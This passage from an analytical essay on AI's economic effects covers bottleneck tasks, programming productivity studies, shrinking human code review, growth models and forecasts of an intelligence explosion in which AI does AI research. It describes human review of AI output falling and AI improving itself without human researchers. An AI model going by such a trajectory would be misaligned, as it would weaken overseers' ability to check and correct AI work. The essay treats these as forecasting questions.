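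The online essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects to the formula's scope instead. It argues that even a mild change in how research is done, with more fields relying heavily on computing to make advances, could double the rate of productivity growth. This is a possibility, not an estimate, but the complaint is fair because Acemoglu's 0.66% covers AI that makes existing tasks cheaper and leaves out AI that invents things.

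### Bottleneck tasks

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when savings are large. As one task gets cheaper, it usually takes up a smaller share of spending, so further savings on it matter less and the remaining tasks matter more. A bottleneck task is one that nobody has automated and that therefore limits the gain from automating the others. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

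$$Y = \left(\sum_i w_i\, y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *Y* is total output, *y* is the amount of each task done, and the weights *w* add up to one. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *σ* is below one, every task is essential, and total output stays limited even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

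Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of the tasks free and unlimited, and that people go on doing the other tasks exactly as before. The free tasks drop out of the sum, and output rises by a factor of

$$(1-s)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, making a share *s* of tasks free multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). Output doubles when half of all tasks are free and rises tenfold when 90% are.

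In a company that fits kitchens, half the work might be design, quotations and ordering, and the other half fitting. If AI makes the office work free, the company can plan every job in perfect detail, which saves the fitters some time, but they still have to install every cupboard. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output doubles. If the office staff then retrain as fitters, the number of fitters doubles and output rises to four times its original level. The standard figures of two and ten leave out this large gain from retraining.

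| Elasticity | Tasks made free | Output if nobody changes task | Output if freed workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.25 | 90% | 2.2 times | 22 times |

AI's effect could still be large despite bottlenecks, since even the lower figures for an elasticity of 0.5 would be enormous for a national economy. But bottlenecks mean that gains this large require a very high degree of automation, and that doing a few tasks ever better is a poor way to achieve them. In the kitchen company, if nobody changes task, making the office work ten times as productive raises output to about 1.8 times its original level, while making it a billion times as productive only doubles output.

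Computing has followed this pattern. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard mathematical operation that a computer does almost instantly, though someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

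Jones and Tonetti tested this idea on American data. They estimate that 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. These numbers are preliminary, and they rely on ChatGPT's research tool to determine which tasks had been automated and when, a step Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

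The delay may also have a cause unrelated to bottlenecks. In their model, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap, so it saves almost nothing at first. The gain builds up afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. A firm that replaced a clerk with an AI agent last month may therefore have fully automated the task with hardly any gain in productivity so far.

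### How much of the gain reaches finished software?

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has advanced furthest there and programmers leave records of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

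Developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. The gain shrinks at each stage from writing code to releasing software. Demirer and colleagues find that this pattern fits a low elasticity, 0.25, between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage.

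Data from four marketplaces for apps and other software show that new apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Perhaps the extra apps aren't very good, or perhaps people need time to discover them. The data can't separate these explanations and exclude the software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be.

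*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before it joins the main code. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month.

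AI probably didn't cause all of that. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month to remove trends that affected everybody, is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Two other methods give smaller effects, one of them not clearly different from zero, though they may count some of AI's effect as part of a general trend over time. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI and took around nine months to double. The gain was small and uncertain in code from before 2022. The company also paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

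These studies can be used to check Acemoglu's other input, the 27% saving in labour. Producing 1.5 times as many pull requests means about a third less developer time for each, and 1.3 times as many releases means about a quarter less. His assumption therefore still looks reasonable for finished products, even in the occupation where AI is strongest. It looks far too low for commits, since 2.8 times as many implies 64% less time for each, but releases are the better guide for estimating GDP because nobody pays for commits.

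### Who checks the work?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the obvious bottleneck was review. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment, rather than just clicking "approve", fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work and covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

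Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the difficulty of checking AI's work will limit automation throughout the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way. They think this explains why AI first succeeded commercially in chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. An agent's month-long audit of a bank, however, could take weeks to check, and a mistake might stay hidden for years.

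Firms have a reason to use more AI output than they can check, because they keep the savings while their customers or the public bear much of the harm if something goes wrong later. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect measured output to rise faster than its real value. They don't think AI reviewers solve the problem, because AI systems may share the blind spots of the systems they check. They also worry about the supply of human experts, who mostly learned their judgement by doing the junior work that AI is now taking over.

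The evidence partly supports this. Human review declined under pressure, but the company kept shipping and the share of changes it later had to undo did not rise, so checking was a limit the company could get around. It is unclear whether reducing review caused harm, because the available measures would not capture security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain.

Open-source AI projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end of the period. The human review rate for these was typically about 8 percentage points below the 80% for other pull requests. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among "fleet operators", the review rate fell below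 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any of their pull requests showed traces of AI.

The limit depends on how much AI output a person can safely approve in an hour. In Demirer and colleagues' model, people are no longer needed at that stage once this quantity is large enough. Catalini and colleagues expect human biology to keep it low. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, are a reason to doubt this. Few programmers check a compiler's output by hand, because compilers have become reliable enough that checking would waste time. AI agents are much less predictable than compilers, but there seems to be no general law that people must inspect a fixed share of what machines produce.

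### Adoption, profits and jobs

Many firms outside software have yet to reach these problems because they aren't using AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in which the question stayed the same. That is quick growth for a business technology, but almost four-fifths of firms still don't use AI. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt a department around AI or only uses it to edit emails.

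Large companies are further along. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in August 2026 that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. This suggests that wider use has not yet affected profits at more firms, though profit is an imperfect measure of productivity. If every kitchen company gets the same free design software, for example, competition may push prices down until customers get most of the benefit and profits return to their earlier level.

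The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records studied by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In their August 2026 update, they find no widespread job displacement, but they find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Critics point to other possible causes. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates then rose sharply, and companies stop hiring workers like junior programmers when money is tight.

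The Stanford group's original 2025 study partly answered this by comparing workers within the same firm, so a shock that hits a whole firm equally can't explain the difference. But a shock that makes a firm cut its junior programmers before its junior accountants could still explain it. The pattern is what we would expect if AI were replacing entry-level work, and it fits the worry about where future experts will come from, but it doesn't establish the cause. So far, the change is also in who has work rather than in total employment.

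### Does diffusion set the pace?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, including the reorganisation of work around it. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, argue that most organisations have added AI to procedures designed for people, and that this, rather than the models' ability, is now the main obstacle to diffusion. For example, an AI system may draft a report in a minute, but the report then waits a week for approval. They compare this with factory electrification, whose benefits were slow to arrive.

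Rebuilding a procedure is expensive. A firm needs data that software can read, rules about what an agent may do, and someone to hold responsible when the agent breaks them. Established firms can afford this but don't want to disrupt their own business, while new firms have more reason to do it but less money. In the meantime, productivity figures may understate actual productivity, because they treat much of the spending on new systems and training as a cost without counting what it builds as output. Economists call the resulting dip and later rise in measured productivity a productivity J-curve.

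Rothschild and colleagues all work at Microsoft, which sells AI to these organisations, and they may understate how much the models' own limitations have slowed automation. In late 2025, agents completed only a few per cent of freelance projects to a client's satisfaction, and redesigning approval processes would not have fixed that. Slow organisational change and the models' limitations probably both contribute, in different proportions for different kinds of work.

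The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan defended it in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. He argued that AI has to learn many jobs by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can progress. Collecting that experience takes time, and few customers want a system to make its early mistakes on them.

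The consequences of errors matter as much as the supply of data. Narayanan observed that AI tools for writing research reports were more useful than agents that shop online, because a bad paragraph is easy to delete and a bad purchase costs money. Like the Epoch AI writer who tested agents on his own work, he expects jobs to shift towards whatever AI can't yet do. On this view, AI will transform the economy gradually, over decades, until a company without AI would be as absurd as one without the internet is today.

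Cotra replied that AI companies may not need to wait for the rest of the economy. They could apply their systems mainly to their own research, train them on simulations and internal work, and develop an AI that learns new tasks as flexibly as a person does. With such an AI, they would not need years of practice in each industry. Other businesses would see little change at first, then a great deal within a few years. She also pointed out that automating every last job takes a long time because it has to wait for the most cautious hospital or law firm, but the first dangerous use of AI needs only one user, who may not care about regulation.

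Cotra expects the economic effects to come late, so today's low adoption figures fit her account about as well as Narayanan's and are only weak evidence against it. It would be more useful to measure transfer, which is how well an AI system trained on games, code and simulations handles work it has never practised. Narayanan agreed that it would count against his view if a system learned a real-world job, such as drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, mostly in the laboratory.

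They also agreed on what to watch inside the AI companies. When Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if these companies were letting AI lead teams, decide on purchases and move significant sums of money, he said this would substantially change his views. Anthropic's estimate that AI at least collaborates in over 90% of its research and development is some evidence of a move in that direction, but collaborating is not the same as being in charge, and the estimate is the company's own. AI companies face bottlenecks too. The developers that He and colleagues studied had unlimited AI, modern tools and an order to double their output, and doing so still took them ten months.

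## Would automating nearly all work make the economy grow much faster?

Tasks that still need people limit how much the economy gains from automating the rest. If AI and robots could do nearly everything, including research, that limit might disappear. Some economists think this would cause explosive growth, with world output rising by 30% or more a year, about ten times the recent rate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count a year's growth as explosive only if output is at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a recovery from a war or a pandemic doesn't qualify.

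An economy growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 20 years at 3.5% and about 2.6 years at 30%. Over 26 years, output would rise to about two and a half times its starting level at 3.5%, and to about 900 times at 30%.

### Why full automation differs in kind

A bakery that makes a profit can buy a second oven. It can also hire a second baker, but only by taking someone from other work, so the country has no more workers than before. The workforce grows only as fast as the population. Each worker therefore has more and more machines to run, and each additional machine adds less to output.

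If AI and robots can do everything a baker does, a bakery can spend its profits on more robot bakers as well as more ovens. The economy can then accumulate labour as it already accumulates machines. If it doubles both, it should be able to double its output, because it could build a copy of every workplace. Economists call this the replication argument.

New ideas add to the effect, because a better way of making bread can spread to every bakery without being reinvented at each one. If AI also does research, a larger economy can pay for more researchers. Their discoveries make all the bakers more productive, so doubling every input more than doubles output.

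Erdil and Besiroglu express this with a production function and an idea equation:

$$Y = A K^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I_A^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, and *K* is everything the economy can accumulate, which after full automation includes the AI workers. When *K* rises by 1%, output rises by *β*%. In the idea equation, $I_A$ is investment in research, *λ* measures how much more investment speeds up progress, and *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if

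$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

To see why, suppose that output rises by 1% and the economy invests the same shares of it in capital and research as before. The extra capital raises output by *β*%, and the extra research eventually raises it by *λ/φ*%. If these add up to more than 1%, each round of growth leads to a larger one.

Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 for *λ/φ* from research by Bloom and colleagues on the American economy. When people do the work, the exponent on capital, *β*, is only about 0.3, so *β* + *λ/φ* is about 0.62 and growth doesn't feed on itself. Full automation could bring *β* close to 1 and the sum to about 1.32. Any *β* above 0.68 would be enough for growth to feed on itself, because the sum would then exceed 1.

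Partial automation leaves bottlenecks, so it has only what economists call a level effect. It raises output, perhaps a great deal, but doesn't permanently change the growth rate.

But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee 30% growth. Taken literally, the equations imply that output becomes infinite on a particular date, so they must stop applying at some point. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the acceleration might be short and end before growth becomes explosive.

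### From theory and history to simulation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out much of the theory in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017). As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, AI that automates research could raise the growth rate or, under some conditions, make it rise without limit. But a few essential tasks that are hard to automate could keep growth modest even if machines do almost everything else. Optimists and sceptics can therefore accept the same model but disagree about how complete automation will be.

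*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, finds a similar feedback loop in history. For most of the past 10,000 years, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Around 1880, people began having fewer children as output grew, which broke the loop. Income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at roughly 2% a year since about 1900. AI could restore the loop by taking the place of the additional people.

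Benjamin Jones, in a review of Davidson's report, doubts that this history makes 30% growth plausible. Early growth was so close to zero that the ratio between one period's growth and the next could be almost anything, and the total increase was only about three percentage points. Growth may also have jumped once, in the nineteenth century, instead of accelerating all along. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses explosive growth as absurd, but it doesn't show that explosive growth is likely. Davidson himself considers stagnation just as plausible, because slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers.

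Erdil and Besiroglu also give a version of the argument that needs no new ideas. If the economy can build digital workers cheaply enough, their numbers alone could make output grow by more than 30% a year. In their model, this happens when a digital worker costs less than

$$\$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Using 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain does, they put the cost at about $15,000. The economy would then have to save 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country. If chips and other equipment lost about 30% of their value each year, it would have to save 40%, as some East Asian countries have done.

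The calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain does ten times as much computation, also a reasonable estimate, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. Falling chip prices could offset this in about eight years at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite. But the $15,000 figure also leaves out the cost of a robot body. They put the cost of an industrial robot for a job like welding at around $100,000, and if every digital worker needed one at that price, the formula would require a saving rate of more than 80%. The argument is therefore much stronger for office work than for baking, unless robots become far cheaper.

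Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show why hardware would still limit growth after full automation. If AI remains a tool, human thinking is the bottleneck, and AI's share of income falls towards zero however good AI gets. In a transition period, AI does some essential tasks alone while others still need people. Once AI can do every essential task, AI can replace human work, a case for which they cite Korinek and Suh (2024). Even then, AI needs chips to run on and machines to act through, so output can grow only as fast as the economy builds them. Nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of this hardware.

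Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines many of these elements in a simulation that anyone can run online. Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. This lets AI do a larger share of tasks and puts more digital workers on each one. Output rises, and part of it is reinvested in AI. Users can slow this loop by adding bottleneck tasks, costs of expanding production quickly, limits on energy, or a fixed input such as land. They can also choose whether people whose work is automated move to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce permanently.

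GATE is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for deciding whether explosive growth will happen. The model assumes the link from compute to automation, and it treats manual and cognitive tasks alike. Some simplifications, such as the standard version's planner who perfectly foresees the returns to AI investment, probably make growth too fast. Others probably make it too slow, particularly the omission of technological progress outside AI. Discoveries throughout the economy are central to Davidson's argument.

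### Would bottlenecks remain?

Benjamin Jones thinks bottleneck tasks are the main reason to doubt explosive growth. Farming, for example, has become so productive that it has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of per cent, so further progress in farming hardly affects total output.

He also doubts that automating a task is always enough. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but twice as many cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Faster travel would take a new way of travelling, and inventing one takes experiments as well as thought. If an AI needs a bigger particle collider to test its theory, it will have to wait for someone to build one.

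Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even incomplete automation could cause explosive growth for a while if it happened quickly. The table again uses the constant-elasticity formula and assumes that freed workers move to the remaining tasks. It also shows the longest transition over which growth would still average 30% a year.

| Tasks left to people | Elasticity | Total rise in output | Longest transition |
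|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 100 times | 18 years |
| 10% | 0.25 | 22 times | 12 years |
| 25% | 0.33 | 8 times | 8 years |
| 25% | 0.25 | 6 times | 7 years |

They consider elasticities as low as 0.33 pessimistic, because estimates for the American economy range from 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour, not how easily one task makes up for another. Demirer and colleagues' figure for software was 0.25. With that value and a tenth of tasks left to people, output would still rise 22-fold. If this took 50 years, it would add only about 6% a year, which would be extraordinary by today's standards but well short of explosive.

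The gains would probably come late. Automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so even a steady pace of automation would produce slow growth at first and very fast growth towards the end. Modest growth today is therefore weak evidence about what full automation would do, and it is important whether automation ever reaches those last tasks.

Some tasks may stay with people because nobody trusts AI to do them unsupervised. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could well prevent explosive growth if it left a quarter of tasks to people and the elasticity was about a third. I expect this version of the objection to matter most if Catalini and colleagues are right about the cost of checking AI's work.

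Demand could have a similar effect. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better, and many may prefer a human therapist or teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences cover 5% to 10% of tasks, too few to prevent a very large rise in output. They add that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if these preferences held back measured output. This matters for later arguments about power, because power doesn't depend on GDP.

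### Materials, regulation and harder ideas

Land and energy set a distant limit on growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. If these resources allowed output to grow a hundredfold, growth of 30% a year could last about 18 years.

A more immediate limit is how fast factories can produce more chips, robots and power stations. China's economy grew about 10% a year for a long period and about 15% at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI would only have to double that peak, and that it could help with the building. But China was catching up with countries that already knew how to build what it needed, an advantage that an economy inventing new industries would not have.

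Regulation could also slow or prevent automation, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that it would work for long, because the gains from ignoring it would be enormous. Britain once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until the government gave up in the 1840s. World growth could speed up even if only one small economy allowed automation. If a country with 1% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would produce half of world output after about 20 years.

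Benjamin Jones is less confident that economic incentives will overcome resistance to automation. Most people live in countries that haven't put existing technology to full use, and incomes there are often a fifth to a twentieth of those in the richest countries, or lower. Airlines and pilots would have good reason to resist a technology that made both worthless, and governments already struggle with much slower change. His evidence shows that bad policy can hold countries back for generations, but not that every country would resist automation at the same time.

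The idea equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through *φ*. Growth would fail to accelerate only if ideas became harder to find much faster than they have in the United States, or if other limits kept *β* low. Even then, a growing supply of digital workers might raise output quickly for a time. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the difficulty of finding new ideas one of the weaker objections, though Jones's point about slow experiments suggests that additional AI researchers may speed up discovery less than additional human researchers have in the past.

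Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. In their introduction, they are less careful and give even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen, which is a stronger claim. They report that Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance, also conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. Jones declined to give a probability but called a 30% growth rate very unlikely.

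### What economists and AI experts forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people for their own forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey that Chivers described. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of invited experts completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers.

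Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or even days, outperform every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, adds that AI could run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive. These abilities count only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people, but the scenario doesn't cover how many businesses adopt it.

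The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress. They then forecast American growth and labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work. The table gives each group's median forecasts, with growth averaged over 2045 to 2049.

| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
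|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Participation is now about 62%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall the economists expect, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest mainly to an ageing population. The economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71% in 2023.

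Growth of 3.5% would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. The United States last had a decade of growth that fast from 1992 to 2001, so such growth would be less unusual than Chivers implies by comparing it with the Second World War. No group's median is close to 30%. The economists are far from certain, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in the rapid scenario, and some AI experts expect well over 10%.

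The economists' forecast is surprisingly low for a world in which AI can do most tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, making just a fifth of tasks free would raise output by 25%, even if nobody changed jobs. The median economist must therefore expect either that businesses will leave much of AI's ability unused for two decades or that bottlenecks will be much tighter. In their written reasons, the economists mention both, including slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict.

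Karger and colleagues acknowledge that showing respondents past growth rates may have anchored their answers. The survey doesn't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, because it covered AI that surpasses people at most tasks rather than nearly all of them, and its forecasts end in 2050 rather than 2100.

### What do the experts disagree about?

People might forecast low growth because they doubt that powerful AI will arrive soon or because they doubt that it would change the economy much. Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about AI's progress rather than its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread.

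They used each economist's low, middle and high forecasts to estimate the range of outcomes that economist considered possible, both overall and in the rapid scenario. They then used these two ranges to infer a third, for slow and moderate progress combined. This let them separate each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement between economists, and differences within a scenario from differences between scenarios.

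| Source of variation in economists' forecasts for 2050 | Growth | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty arising from which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement arising from how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

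Most of the variation comes from the uncertainty that individual economists report. Their disagreements are overwhelmingly about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy. For growth, these disagreements account for more than fifty times as much variation as disagreements about AI's progress.

The economists do disagree about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of about 17% or less, while another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement hardly affects the growth forecasts because most of them expect fairly similar growth in every scenario. It would matter a great deal if they believed that rapid progress would bring growth of 30%.

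The method has limits. Economists may have imagined different AI systems when asked about rapid progress, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may really be about AI. Karger and colleagues also discarded between 11% and 21% of the economists' estimated ranges, depending on the question, because the ranges were inconsistent with one another. Cunningham may still be right about the people who forecast explosive growth, since the sample probably includes few of them and they may expect AI far beyond the rapid scenario.

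Still, better AI models alone may not bring the forecasts closer together. When the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel answered similar questions in February 2026, it considered rapid progress more likely than the survey's participants had, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same as theirs.

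## What happens when AI does the research that improves AI?

Karger and colleagues asked what AI of a given ability would do to the economy, and left open how AI would reach that ability. That could depend largely on one small industry, AI research. If AI takes over this research, the next system may be better at billing, drafting contracts and AI research itself, whereas taking over a hospital's billing just makes that billing cheaper.

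AI research is also a convenient job for AI to take over. Its inputs and outputs are mostly software, so it needs no robots, and the companies that do it already have the best models and don't need to win customers first. It employs very few people compared with retail or medicine, so automating it completely would barely change the figures on adoption and jobs. Cotra had this route in mind when she told Narayanan that AI companies might not have to wait for the rest of the economy.

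An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, with each improvement coming sooner than the last. AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. It might double the speed of research only once, or each discovery might take so much more work than the last that the extra speed only keeps progress from slowing down.

### The milestones of the AI Futures Model

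The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed public attempt to forecast this process. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its model simulates AI progress many times with different settings, chosen by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. They say that data support only some of the settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model has five main milestones:

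- An automated coder can do all the programming at a leading AI project. Working without people, it gets as much done as the project's human programmers would without AI.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do the rest of the research too, with judgement as good as if every researcher on the project matched the best one.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the project's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median researcher.
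- Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.
- Superintelligence is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

The definitions also limit the AI's share of the project's computing power, to 5% for the automated coder and 1% for the superhuman researcher. Without a limit, an AI might match the staff only by using all the chips, which would leave none for experiments.

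The later milestones would be hard to recognise. The model measures the gaps in standard deviations, so if the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent one is nine above it. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion is that far above the median. Nobody has met such a researcher, so the scale gives little idea of what one could do. The model's step from research ability to general ability is also weak, and the group calls its own treatment of that step very rough.

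Even the automated coder is hard to define in a way that can be checked. The AI Futures Project's short test is whether a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company faces this choice, so two forecasters who disagreed about whether AI had passed the test could not settle the matter by observing what companies do. The group acknowledged the weakness but replied that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

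The milestones divide the forecast into three phases. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing what to study, picking experiments and learning from their results. This phase ends with the superhuman researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Research taste matters because computing power is limited. Suppose a company has enough chips for a hundred large experiments a month. A million perfect programmers would prepare those experiments faster, but they couldn't run more than a hundred. Chips limit this company as fitters limited the kitchen company. Better taste still helps, because the company can choose a better hundred experiments. In the group's August 2026 update, Lifland's median estimate was that the best researchers' taste is worth about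 four times the median researcher's.

Companies might also ease the limit by turning to research that needs fewer chips, as Lifland expects they would if they had a vast supply of AI labour. But a better training method doesn't improve AI until a company has trained a model with it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this training time to their forecasting model, which lowered the predicted chance of very fast progress after the automated coder.

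### When does each doubling come sooner?

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), model the case where AI improves its own software on a fixed supply of chips. The outcome depends mostly on a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given chip can do, and cumulative effort is all the research anyone has done so far. If *S* is efficiency and *R* is cumulative effort, then

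$$S \propto R^{\,r}$$

To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *R* by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient also provides twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Dividing the extra work by the extra researchers gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

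$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 0.71 times as long. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work, so even with twice as many researchers it takes 1.19 times as long.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Five doublings, if the first takes a year |
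|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.3 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.56 | 0.78 | 3.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 years |
| 2.77 | 0.64 | 2.5 years |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient, and the table shows that this can take less than a decade even when *r* is below 1. The gap between high and low values of *r* widens with later doublings. With *r* = 2, the formula predicts an unlimited number of doublings within the first three and a half years. With *r* = 0.8, the tenth doubling alone takes almost five years. But software can't become infinitely efficient, so an acceleration would eventually end, and *r* would probably fall as the easy improvements ran out.

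*AI 2027* used *r* values of 1.56 and 2.77 at different points in its forecast. It calculated them from a guess, not from measurements, about how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32 for the American economy is roughly the same kind of ratio. At 0.32, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last, so an explosion on fixed hardware requires returns to research effort to be at least three times as high in AI as in research in general.

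Davidson and Houlden base their estimate mainly on how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen. They then raise the estimate because AI has also become more capable at a given level of computing power. But companies were buying more chips for experiments over the same period, so some of the progress that appears to result from researchers' effort may have come from the added chips, which would not be available in the fixed-hardware case.

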